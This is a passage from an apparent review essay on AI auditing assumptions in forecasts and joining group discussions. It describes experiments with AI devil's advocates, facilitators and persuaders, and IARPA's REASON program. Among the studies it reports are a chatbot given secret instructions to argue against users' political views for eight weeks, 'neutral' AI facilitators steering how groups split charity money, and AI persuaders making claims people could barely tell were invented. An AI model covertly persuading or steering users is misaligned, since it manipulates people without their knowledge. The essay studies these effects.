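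In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examine a way to combine human and machine decisions that keeps people in charge. A person and a machine decide independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers applied this rule to existing data from six tasks, including two sets of geopolitical forecasts, and compared it with a majority vote of three people.

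The tree beat the vote on all six tasks, by 10.4 percentage points on one set of forecasts and 4.5 on the other, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the machine alone on every task.

The tree overrules the machine only when both people disagree with it, so it beats the machine only if two people who agree are right more often than the machine is. Two people who are each right 70% of the time, and err independently, are right about 84% of the time when they agree. With a machine that is right 80% of the time, the tree is right about 83% of the time, but with a machine that is right 90% of the time, the tree is right only about 87% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. People's errors usually overlap, which makes their agreement less reliable, so an even less accurate machine can outperform the tree.

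Berger and colleagues converted all forecasts to "will happen" or "won't", so a change from 80% to 62% would not have counted. One of the models they used was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems far outperform. Schoenegger and colleagues had expected human help to lose its value eventually. They cite chess, where a human partner could improve a computer's play for only about ten years.

An audit can still beat averaging when the analyst knows something the model doesn't. Suppose the analyst has read a secret report confirming that the wages will arrive, so the analyst's 80% forecast is right. Averaging it with the model's 60% gives 70%, which worsens the expected score by 0.01. If the model instead asks "What makes you sure the wages will arrive?", the forecast doesn't get worse, because the analyst can answer.

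In the other case, the model shares the forecaster's assumption, so averaging leaves it in place. The tree would fail here too, because it calls in the second person only when the first disagrees with the machine. An audit might still find the assumption, since Li and colleagues found that models report far more false premises when told to look for them.

This suggests how an office with hundreds of forecasts could divide its effort. Comparing each one with a model's independent forecast takes almost no work, and a large gap shows where to spend an hour looking for the assumption behind it. Where the two forecasts agree, a quick AI-run check of assumptions is the only one of these methods that could find a shared mistake. Planners also need to know which assumption to watch or hedge against, and an average doesn't show that.

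### A list without a number

No published experiment appears to give forecasters a list of their assumptions and withhold the AI's probability. The closest is a side study by Ming, in which 30 people worked with a small model trained to ask questions instead of giving answers. People who would otherwise have adopted the model's answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that the model's answer, rather than the conversation, had helped such people in the main study. The 30% of participants who worked back and forth with the model, compared with 21% in the main study, scored 0.042. Users rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10.

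The comparison is rough because Ming recruited these people separately, gave them one of the weakest models, and again sorted them afterwards. Asking questions also covers more than listing assumptions.

A proper trial would first ask people to write a forecast and a paragraph of reasons. For each question, the researchers would then randomly assign what each person gets before revising the forecast. Sometimes people would get only a few minutes to think again, because a second look may help without any AI. Other times they would get the model's list of the assumptions in their paragraph, its probability without reasons, or both. The researchers could also score a simple average of the person's first forecast and the model's without recruiting anyone else.

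The model's list of assumptions must not reveal its probability. The model should write "This assumes the wages continue" rather than "The wages will probably stop", which is almost a forecast. Researchers can test whether the list reveals the probability by asking outsiders to guess it from the list alone.

Another group should see assumptions that are genuine but hardly matter to the forecast, such as the president staying in office. If this list lowers forecasts as much as the list of important assumptions does, people are reacting to the list's length or vividness, as the research on unpacking predicts. The trial should also record confidence, to check whether the lists make people more confident without making them more accurate.

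The number of questions limits such a trial more than the number of people, because everyone who forecasts the same truce is scored on the same outcome. If every forecast contains a mistake as large as the one about the wages, detecting a full correction takes 230 questions. Detecting a partial correction, in which readers move only from 80% to 71%, takes about 100, because it gives three-quarters of the expected improvement in score with half the random variation. If only one forecast in four contains such a mistake, detecting the partial correction takes about 430.

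## Experiments in which AI joins a group's discussion

A model that audits one analyst's forecast has to persuade one person. In a group, rank, politeness and the wish to finish the meeting also affect how people respond to the same objections, and some members may know things that their colleagues don't. Researchers have put AI into group discussions as a devil's advocate, which argues against a position, and as a facilitator, which asks questions, draws out quiet members and summarizes without taking a side. Some of these experiments measured whether the group got the right answer, while others mainly measured how the members felt.

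### An AI devil's advocate

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of an AI devil's advocate in groups, with 350 people in 120 groups. Groups of three read profiles of eight real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, members first made a private prediction, then saw the recommendation of a program called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and made a final prediction. The majority view became the group's decision.

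The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a weakness by leaving Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of the past cases they trained it on. In the experiment, it was right 37.5% of the time for such defendants and 62.5% of the time for the others. Participants had practiced on examples that included none of these defendants, and RiskComp got three-quarters of those examples right. A group that trusted it equally for everyone was therefore making a hidden assumption that it worked as well on these defendants as on those in the examples.

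The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5 and varied in two ways. It attacked either the majority's first prediction or RiskComp's recommendation. It also either posted only three short criticisms at the start of the discussion, or replied whenever a member argued for the position it had to attack. Some groups had no devil's advocate.

Of the four versions, only the one that took part in the discussion and argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. Chiang and colleagues report a gain of 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about 7 percentage points, or one extra correct decision for every two groups. The result was barely statistically significant and was one of four such comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

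Most of the gain was on ordinary defendants. None of the four versions significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, even on the defendants missing from its training data, where the groups' trust was least justified. One likely reason is that the researchers had told the devil's advocate what RiskComp recommended but not how RiskComp was trained. In one group it asked the right question, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?", but nobody in the group had the information to answer it. An AI auditor could likewise ask whether the fighters' wages will continue and get no answer, because nobody in the group has read the paymaster's budget.

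The versions of the advocate that attacked the majority's own view had no significant effect. This is discouraging for audits, which usually have to challenge the group's own forecast. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model argued less convincingly than someone who really disagreed would have, or that its criticism hurt members' confidence and made them less willing to talk. When the advocate took part in the discussion, groups talked less if it attacked the majority than if it attacked RiskComp. But only 17 groups had an advocate that both took part and attacked the majority, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

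GPT-3.5 also argued poorly. It sometimes repeated an argument several times or asked about information that the profiles didn't contain, and some participants began to ignore or mock it. Current models should make better objections, but members may still dismiss them as just part of the procedure.

Some of the benefit may not require a conversation. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), design students working alone reported more rethinking with either written prompts or an argumentative AI than with plain reflection.

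### When the doubter is the junior member

The members of Chiang's groups were strangers of equal rank, but in an office the person with doubts may have the least power to press them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, recreated this imbalance with 48 people in 12 groups. Three "seniors" and one "junior" in each group chatted online about which employee to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus.

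Each group did one task without AI and one with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument to the emerging consensus after about every eight messages. With the AI, members' satisfaction with the process rose from 5.1 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9. Psychological safety, or how free people feel to disagree without being punished, rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. A junior said it helped not to be the only one with a different opinion. A senior said the AI's comments were useful at first but became easier to ignore as the discussion went on.

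Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested a second version in a larger study, with 96 people in 24 groups. This version was meant to let the junior object without risk. The junior could send the AI a private message, which the AI reworded and posted as its own opinion. The AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, so that the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior. The seniors didn't know the private channel existed.

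This version made the juniors feel worse. They rated their psychological safety at 3.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.3 without AI, and felt more excluded and less influential. They rated their satisfaction with the decision at 3.3, compared with 5.1 for juniors whose groups had only the AI's own counterarguments. They typed more, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

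The interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors watched the group pass over their ideas and couldn't defend them without revealing that the ideas were theirs. They also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and by then the discussion might have moved on. Some wondered who would be responsible if the AI's version of their argument changed the decision.

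A manager might consider using a model this way to bring out private doubts about a forecast. But Nemeth's experiments suggest that dissent has more effect when it comes from someone who holds the view, and the rewording removed that person from the discussion. The seniors might have paid more attention to a message labeled as coming from an anonymous colleague, but the study did not test this.

The two papers appear to overlap. Both report the same average safety rating (4.08) and the same spread for juniors whose AI only posted counterarguments, so the 12 groups from 2025 are probably half of the 24. If so, only 12 juniors used each version, and the two papers should not count as independent support for AI counterarguments. The averages imply that, in rounds without AI, the juniors assigned to the rewording version rated their safety at about 4.8, while the other juniors rated theirs at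 about 3.7. Such a large difference between two small sets of people shows how much luck can affect these figures. It also means that the fall to 3.2 is larger than the published averages suggest.

Neither paper shows whether the AI improved a decision, because the tasks had no correct answer. Participants also reported which option they preferred only after the discussions, so the results can't show whether a counterargument changed anyone's mind. In the larger study, the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, so most of the juniors who felt better about the outcome had probably still lost the argument.

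### Getting the facts out of the group

Sometimes one member of a group already knows the fact that undermines an assumption. Suppose one of five analysts has seen a draft budget with no money for the fighters' wages, while the other four have seen only reassuring reports. If that analyst doesn't mention the budget, or mentions it once and nobody discusses it, the forecast stays at 80%.

Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile. They distribute facts among a group's members so that each member's share favors a worse option, and the best option becomes clear only when the members combine what they know. Groups often fail because they spend their time discussing facts everybody already has, and because members tend to share facts that support the option they already prefer.

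Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 281 groups of five, with 1,475 participants. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The 30 facts, ten about each city, were each good, bad or neutral. If a good fact counts as plus one and a bad fact as minus one, all 30 facts give Eldoron 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member's own facts give Myloria 3 points and Eldoron only 1 or 2.

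The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions. Some groups worked alone, and some saw a one-time reminder that members might have different information. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant chosen at random or GPT-4o. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to track pros and cons, and neither saw any of the facts. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and replied whenever a member addressed it.

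| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member shared at least one fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Group chose Eldoron, the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Group would have chosen Eldoron by adding up the facts it mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more facts than groups working alone. Neither the reminder nor the human facilitator produced a clear improvement, as the AI did. The AI did this mainly by getting the quietest members to contribute more. On average, 68% of its messages addressed a particular person, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. The human facilitators had no special training, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is better than a professional facilitator.

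The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Groups with the AI chose Eldoron slightly less often than groups working alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With about 70 groups in each condition, the AI could plausibly have lowered the chance of a correct choice by as much as about 23 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 7, so the results rule out a large benefit for this facilitator on this task.

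The last row of the table shows that in 63% of the groups with the AI, the facts on the screen were enough to identify Eldoron, but only 23% chose it. Alsobay and colleagues estimated that facts about Myloria had nearly twice as much influence on the choice as facts about Eldoron. Every member started out preferring Myloria, and many seem to have kept that preference as evidence against it accumulated. The equivalent failure in an assumption audit would be to list the assumptions well but not revise the forecast.

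A newer paper, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), reports the opposite result. Groups of three worked on another pooled-information task, with 46 groups in each condition. Without AI, 32.6% of the groups chose correctly. With an AI facilitator, 56.5% did, whether it worked at the level of individual members or of the whole group. The improvement is likely between about 7 and 41 percentage points.

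The estimates from the two experiments differ by about 32 points, more than chance would usually produce, so some difference in the tasks, groups or facilitators probably matters a great deal. Group size may be one reason, because each member of a group of three has more time to speak and there are fewer people to persuade to change their first choice. The newer experiment had no human facilitator, so it can't show whether a person would have helped just as much. That experiment is still the best evidence that an AI in the discussion can lead groups to better decisions.

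### Steering a group that divides real money

Alsobay and colleagues did not ask their AI facilitator for a decision, because they wanted the choice to feel like the group's own. But an AI that nobody asks to decide may still cause steering, a measurable shift in the decisions of the people it assists. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) looked for steering in two experiments in which 879 people helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities.

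The participants worked in groups of three for three rounds. In each round, the members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the split by text chat for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. The researchers scored how closely the members agreed, with 100 meaning complete agreement. Everyone knew that groups that agreed more had more influence over where the $7,200 went.

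The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each had a simple instruction to help the group reach a consensus. The second, with 675 people, compared groups that had no facilitator with groups that had one of two styles of Gemini facilitator. One style summarized what people had said. The other watched for particular problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and intervened when it detected one. Both styles had instructions not to introduce their own ideas.

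| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarizing | Problem-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement during the discussion (points) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three people, per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in how much each person wrote (lower is more equal) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
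| Change in the Global Fund for Women's share (percentage points) | | −3.8 | −5.5 |

Neither style significantly changed how much the groups agreed. There was little room for improvement, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

The facilitators changed where the money went, which a researcher looking only at agreement would have missed. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. For a charity that would otherwise get a third of a round's budget, a 5.5-point drop is a loss of a sixth of its money. In the first experiment, groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than people did without AI.

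The transcripts suggest that a neutral facilitator can do this by restating a member's proposal as a set of percentages, which then becomes the starting point for everyone else. In one discussion, a member had given 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had split everything equally between the animal charities but was willing to change. Gemini restated both splits, and nine seconds later the first member offered to raise each animal charity to 50% too. Gemini then asked whether everyone was comfortable with giving the orphans nothing, and invited anyone to argue for a small share for them. Nobody did, and the group settled on the 50/50 split.

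The size of the shift is less certain than whether one occurred. Parisi and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory. It makes 18 comparisons, one for each of nine charities under two styles of facilitator, and the largest of many estimates tends to be exaggerated. The 5.5-point result would remain statistically significant after a correction for 18 comparisons. But it compares the groups' final allocations, so it could partly reflect chance differences in what members wanted before they talked. The researchers had members' initial allocations and could have subtracted them.

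The problem-spotting facilitator came closest to an auditor, because it was supposed to notice when people agreed too quickly. It identified this problem more often than any other, 636 times in all. In 525 of those cases it checked whether everyone really agreed, and in only 63 did it ask for a reason. If three analysts all settle on 80% because they share an unstated assumption about wages, they can truthfully confirm that they agree without revealing that assumption.

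When people compared the three rounds at the end, they preferred having a facilitator, and many said it had made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues conclude that people trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the AI was steering them. The surveys had no direct question about trust, so this conclusion is based on stated preferences, and the evidence for it is weaker than the good evidence for the preference itself. The ratings people gave immediately after each round were about the same with and without AI.

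Participants preferred having a facilitator even though their contributions were about as unequal as before and they wrote slightly fewer messages. The more talkative models in the first experiment wrote a lot. GPT-5 mini averaged 579 words per round, while the three people together wrote about 100.

### What these tasks share with forecasting

Chiang's experiment is the closest of these to forecasting, because the groups predicted real events and the researchers knew what had happened. But the groups could only answer yes or no, so the experiment could not detect revisions too small to change the answer. Every member also read the same profile, so nobody had private information to contribute.

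Unlike in Chiang's task, members in the pooled-information tasks hold different facts, as analysts on a team often do. But together they always hold enough to find the answer, and they can take every fact as true. With the worst hidden assumptions, nobody on the team has the decisive fact because nobody has looked for it. If none of the five analysts has read the budget, asking the quiet one to speak won't reveal what is in it. An auditor would also have to ask which facts nobody has, and Alsobay's facilitator was not instructed to do that.

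The charity task is the least like forecasting, because there is no true answer to how much an orphanage deserves. The researchers also rewarded groups for agreeing, while a forecasting group gains nothing by agreeing on the wrong number. But the mechanism Parisi and colleagues describe could easily affect forecasts, which are also percentages that people propose, repeat and compromise on.

Steering can improve or worsen a group's forecast, and researchers can measure which it does. Suppose three analysts privately give the truce an 82%, 78% and 50% chance of holding, an average of 70%. A facilitator keeps repeating the 50% in its summaries, and the average falls to 64.5%. If the third analyst has seen the budget and the true chance is 62%, the shift cuts the group's avoidable error, measured by expected Brier score, by about nine-tenths, from 0.0064 to 0.0006. If the third analyst has misunderstood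 the question and the true chance is 80%, the same shift more than doubles that error, from 0.010 to 0.024.

Repeating an unusual proposal therefore helps when the person who made it knows something relevant and hurts when that person was careless. A facilitator that does not ask for reasons can't tell which is the case. One such shift does little harm, but a facilitator that runs every meeting in an agency could push many forecasts in the same direction, and averaging the groups' answers does not cancel shared errors.

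Researchers could measure this with Parisi's design. Each member of a forecasting group would write down a private forecast before and after the discussion, and half of the groups would have an AI facilitator. The researchers would score both sets of forecasts once the events resolved. The forecasts made before the discussion show what the group would have said without talking, and the groups without AI show the effect of discussion alone. None of the experiments described here ran this test, and in those by Chiang, Lee, Alsobay and Parisi, the AI's job was not to list the group's assumptions. They are evidence about how groups respond to AI in a discussion, but only indirect evidence about assumption audits.

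### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of an audit

An office that tries an AI auditor will probably ask its staff whether they found it useful, because asking is easy and the forecasts may take months to resolve. In these experiments, relying on participants' answers to that question would often have led to the wrong conclusion.

In Chiang's experiment, members of the most accurate groups, who had argued with the interactive critic of RiskComp, rated their own performance at 4.1 out of 5, the lowest of any condition. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8, compared with 4.4 in groups with no devil's advocate. Their discussions were also the longest, about 200 words longer than those of groups without one. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument was uncomfortable even though it helped.

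In Alsobay's experiment, people rated the AI facilitator as better than the human one at drawing out information and pulling it together, but also as more distracting. The AI did draw out more information, but the groups it facilitated did not make better choices. In Parisi's first experiment, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude Haiku, which wrote less than half as much. Agreement rose slightly more in the groups with Haiku, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

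These ratings mislead because members can see how the discussion went but not whether the answer was right. They notice whether they got a turn, whether someone summarized their point and whether the meeting ended in agreement. A facilitator can provide all of these while leading three people to the same mistake. An effective audit often makes the discussion less smooth, because it brings up an assumption that someone would rather not discuss. People also gave very low ratings to Ming's model that only asked questions.

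Parisi and colleagues point out that this could also affect which AI systems exist. Companies train and select many models partly by which responses people prefer. In a group, that process would reward a facilitator that members find effective, whether or not the group's decisions improve.

Discomfort is not evidence of a good audit either. The juniors whose views the AI reworded were the least satisfied people in Lee's larger experiment, and they were ignored. Coulthart's survey of analysts suggests that satisfaction may still help predict whether people will keep using a tool, so an office may drop an irritating auditor long before enough forecasts have resolved to show whether it worked.

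## AI assumption checks in practice and who frames the question

In 2023, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set out to build an AI auditor for analysts' drafts through a program called REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online). An analyst writing in Microsoft Word would press a button and get comments on the draft's evidence and reasoning.

REASON was meant to give analysts comments, not write their reports. Its manager, Steven Rieber, explained in DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips* that software writing intelligence reports would have to be nearly perfect, whereas an analyst can ignore a bad comment. Rieber had earlier taught analysts structured techniques and found that they were too busy to use them. According to the program's call for proposals, reprinted by HSToday, some of the comments might come from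 running such techniques automatically.

### How IARPA planned to test REASON

Teams building REASON must develop software that finds evidence the draft left out, identifies strengths and weaknesses in its reasoning, and turns both into comments that help the analyst improve it. In answers to bidders, IARPA described how independent testers would score each of these three tasks. Each round of testing has about 25 problems per task. For each draft, the software may list up to eight strengths and weaknesses and up to eight pieces of evidence from a fixed collection, which includes at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news organizations. Evidence that repeats an earlier item earns less credit.

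Once in each of the program's two phases, people use the software to write reports, and raters score the reports on six of the ODNI standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. Scoring the reports is a better test than asking whether analysts liked the comments, but five of the six scores describe the report rather than the forecast. IARPA left the method for judging accuracy to a later test plan.

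IARPA anticipated false rigor. It wanted software that could distinguish real strengths in a draft from apparent ones, and when bidders asked what that meant, it answered that a report can be well written or persuasive without being well reasoned.

One bidder proposed software that would also point to evidence nobody had collected yet, for example by telling an analyst that a claim "would be much stronger if you can find evidence" of a certain kind. IARPA replied that the software could cite only items in the collection. In the ceasefire case, it could cite an old article about the foreign state's budget troubles. It would get no credit on the evidence task for pointing out that nobody has read next year's budget, although it might still list this as a weakness in the reasoning.

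IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites Curveball, who fabricated the claims about Iraq's mobile laboratories, to explain why analysts need the program. REASON would help an analyst who had overlooked the contrary evidence. But the analyst who defended Curveball at the CIA meeting in December 2002 had heard the doubts and argued against them, and might have done the same with a comment from REASON in the margin.

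IARPA appears not to have published any results from *REASON*, and its page for the program lists no contractors or findings. Proposals were due in May 2023 and the two phases last 42 months in total, so the program could not have finished before about November 2026. Its designers also could not have foreseen how quickly AI would improve. Rieber said at the outset that high-quality reports written by AI were a long way off.

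### Tools that analysts built for themselves

In *LLM SATs FTW* (Roberts, 2025), Scott Roberts, who teaches cybersecurity at Utah State University, presented three tools, including one for the key assumptions check. It listed 30 assumptions in a report on North Korean IT workers. The sample output on his slides illustrates the list's "varying quality". One item reads "The document assumes that North Korean IT workers are involved in cybercrime activities", followed by examples. Another lists the workers' use of false identities and front companies as an assumption.

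These are the report's findings with "the document assumes" added in front. A hidden assumption would be something the report relies on but doesn't state, for example that the front companies its researchers found are typical of those they didn't find. An analyst could check all 30 items on this list without examining the report's weakest point.

The user of Roberts's ACH tool asks a question, such as who planted a backdoor in XZ, a widely used piece of free software. GPT-4 lists hypotheses, then evidence for and against each one, then scores each item from −5 to +5. The tool adds up the scores and ranks the hypotheses. According to mattdot's notes on *LLM SATs FTW*, Roberts found that a single request was not enough for ACH, and he considers it essential that an analyst reviews the exported table and can change the scores.

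The tool adds up evidence on both sides, a sensible departure from Heuer's rule that most of the British analysts also made. Its more serious weakness is that the model supplies the hypotheses, the evidence and the scores. If GPT-4 never lists the right culprit, no score can reveal the omission, and the analyst has to notice that a column is missing from a finished table.

Roberts concludes that language models don't replace analysts, but that a tool only has to be "better than the best available human". That standard is reasonable for someone who works alone and would otherwise do no check, but less reassuring for a team that already has a skeptical colleague.

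*Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026), a blog post about a weekend project, describes Robin Dimyanoglu's attempt to automate a whole intelligence team with AI agents in six roles. One interviews the customer and breaks the request into smaller questions. A second plans what to collect, using sources with trust scores. A third collects material and copies it word for word, but isn't given the question, so that it can't favor evidence for a particular answer. A coordinator picks techniques, a group of analyst agents generates scenarios, tries to refute them and checks assumptions, and a reporter writes up the result.

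Dimyanoglu's answer to the title's question is "Apparently Not". This is one person's verdict on a weekend's work, and a better-built team of agents might do better, but weaknesses in the design would help explain the disappointing result. The interviewer sets the question before any analysis begins, and every later agent works within it. A collector that isn't given the question can't recognize an unexpected fact that bears on it. If all the agents run on one model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and in Schneider and Schramm's experiment, discussion among copies of one model did not improve forecasts. Finally, the reporter has to present the main judgment so that a customer can read it in under 30 seconds without going through the caveats, where the assumptions would also be.

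### Two audits of one forecast

An auditor can influence a forecast without offering a conclusion, because somebody has to decide which assumptions go on the list. Suppose the ceasefire analyst, still at 80%, gives the same draft to two models and gets these lists:

| Audit A | Audit B |
|---|---|
| The foreign state pays the fighters' wages in all six months | Both governments keep gaining from their trade deal |
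| Fighters who go unpaid do not turn to robbery | The monitors' reports are broadly reliable |
| Commanders who ignored the last order obey the next one | Outside powers go on supporting the truce |
| Neither side rearms at night, when monitors don't visit | The opposition goes on backing the truce |

Every line is a fair statement of something the forecast depends on, and neither list contains a probability or an opinion.

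Audit A lists payment of the wages first, as a separate assumption. The analyst puts the chance of payment at 70% and the truce's chance of holding without it at 20%, and arrives at 62%, as before. Audit B covers the wages only implicitly, under the assumption that "outside powers go on supporting the truce". That wording makes the analyst think of diplomats and monitors, so the analyst rates the assumption at 95%. If the truce again has a 20% chance without that support, the forecast falls only to 77%. The same analyst, using the same evidence, gives forecasts 15 points apart in the two audits.

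How finely the list divides the risks also affects the forecast. Audit A lists robbery by unpaid fighters separately, although it is one of the ways missing wages would end the truce. Suppose the analyst treats it as an independent risk, gives it a 20% chance, and again puts the truce's chance of holding at 20% if it happens. The forecast drops from 62% to about 54% because the analyst has counted much of the same risk twice.

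The order of the lines could matter too. A group with an hour to spend may not reach the fourth line, and a devil's advocate who picks one or two assumptions to attack will probably pick from those the group has already discussed. Wording also affects how easily an assumption fails. One late payday would disprove an assumption that says "in all six months", while one that says "broadly reliable" could survive several false reports.

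Both audits also omit the possibilities that the analyst and the minister mean different things by "holds", that six months is the wrong period, and that the minister would be better off asking whether civilians are safer. Both models kept to the truce because that was the subject of the forecast the analyst submitted.

Audit A is better if the wages are in doubt, but audit B does less harm if a secret report has already confirmed them. An analyst can't tell which list is better by reading them, but seeing both shows that somebody made a choice. With only one list, the choice is easy to miss, and a manager who counts the lines marked "uncertain" may think the count describes the forecast rather than the list.

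### Do AI systems frame problems more than people do?

Some intelligence scholars argue that generative AI now shapes how analysts frame problems before analysis begins. Earlier technology gave analysts more data and faster processing but left interpretation to people. Generative AI also proposes hypotheses, summarizes the evidence and drafts the narrative, so it affects how analysts understand the problem and which options they compare. A human colleague does this too, but an AI can do it at every stage of the work and for every analyst in an agency.

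Their argument draws on a theory from cognitive science that thinking takes place across people, tools and surroundings, not only in individual heads. If so, adding AI to an office changes how the whole office thinks. Analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative. Junior analysts may lose the back-and-forth with mentors that teaches them judgment, and the office may drift toward mainstream interpretations. Under time pressure, analysts end up approving or rejecting an AI's account instead of making sense of the evidence themselves.

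The proposed remedies are to label what the AI contributed and describe the prompts, require dissent and structured techniques that keep human thinking central, use several models alongside human judgment, train analysts in AI's limits, keep logs, and review cases in which AI led to a mistake.

Nobody has measured how much AI changes the questions that analysts ask, so the claim that it does remains an argument. The charity experiment gives it some support, because facilitators told to add no ideas of their own still moved money between causes. Requiring structured techniques is a weaker remedy than it looks, since analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not make analysts more accurate and assigned dissent had less effect than genuine dissent.

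The counterargument is that somebody always frames the problem. A manager who asks "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" has already assumed the weapons exist, which shapes the analysis more than any list of assumptions could. Before the 1973 war, one research staff framed the question for the whole Israeli government. Paper forms also frame the problem. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has no step for base rates, and most of the British analysts who used it left them out.

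An AI's framing is also easier to study than a human chief's. The analyst can read the prompt, change one word and run it again on the same draft. Nobody can rerun a 2002 meeting with a different person chairing it. An office worried about the choice between audits A and B could generate twenty lists and count how often the wages appear.

The analyst sees only part of what shapes a chatbot's answer. The answer also depends on the chatbot's training and on standing instructions from the company that runs it, which users normally don't see. A popular model's habits also spread further than one chief's, because they affect every office that uses the model. On balance, AI probably makes framing easier to examine but framing mistakes more widespread, so the benefit depends on whether people examine the framing.

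### Open persuasion and covert persuasion

In 2026, two teams of researchers published experiments on how far AI can move people's opinions, and their results seem to conflict.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with competitive and professional persuaders. In the main experiments, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI moved them about 14 points toward its side, relative to people who had chatted about something unrelated. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points. After coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, the debaters moved them about 10 points.

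Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

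These figures are probably near the upper limit of an assumption audit's influence because an audit, unlike an AI devil's advocate, is not normally instructed to persuade. But an audit with 30 assumptions and a paragraph on each has the quality that made the AI persuasive, whether or not the assumptions matter, so an analyst who lowers a forecast after reading it may be responding to its length.

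Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had faded from about 13 points to 2. The fading would do little to help forecasters, who submit their revised numbers the same day.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who had not asked for it. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for ordinary tasks, with four weeks at the start to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

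Support for a $1,500 monthly payment moved by 21 percentage points after the one open conversation but by only 1 point, which could be due to chance, after eight weeks of covert argument. On a broader scale of attitudes, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Its users rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it.

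Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracy. The same reasoning makes their result less reassuring for audits, because the analyst brings the forecast to the AI, asks about it and reads the whole answer.

A side experiment in the same study comes closer to an audit. In the third week, before the covert argument began, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told to present either a favorable or a balanced view. The favorable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for covert argument over eight weeks and 0.36 for the open conversation. About three-fifths of the shift remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics and measures differ, but slanted answers to questions people were asked to raise seem to have much more influence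 than slanted asides.

Both teams measured opinions, which have no correct answer, and neither tried to persuade analysts defending a forecast. Specialists may be harder to persuade. But these results suggest that an office should worry less about hidden remarks in everyday chats than about a long document that it asks for, trusts and reads closely.

### What the evidence says about safeguards

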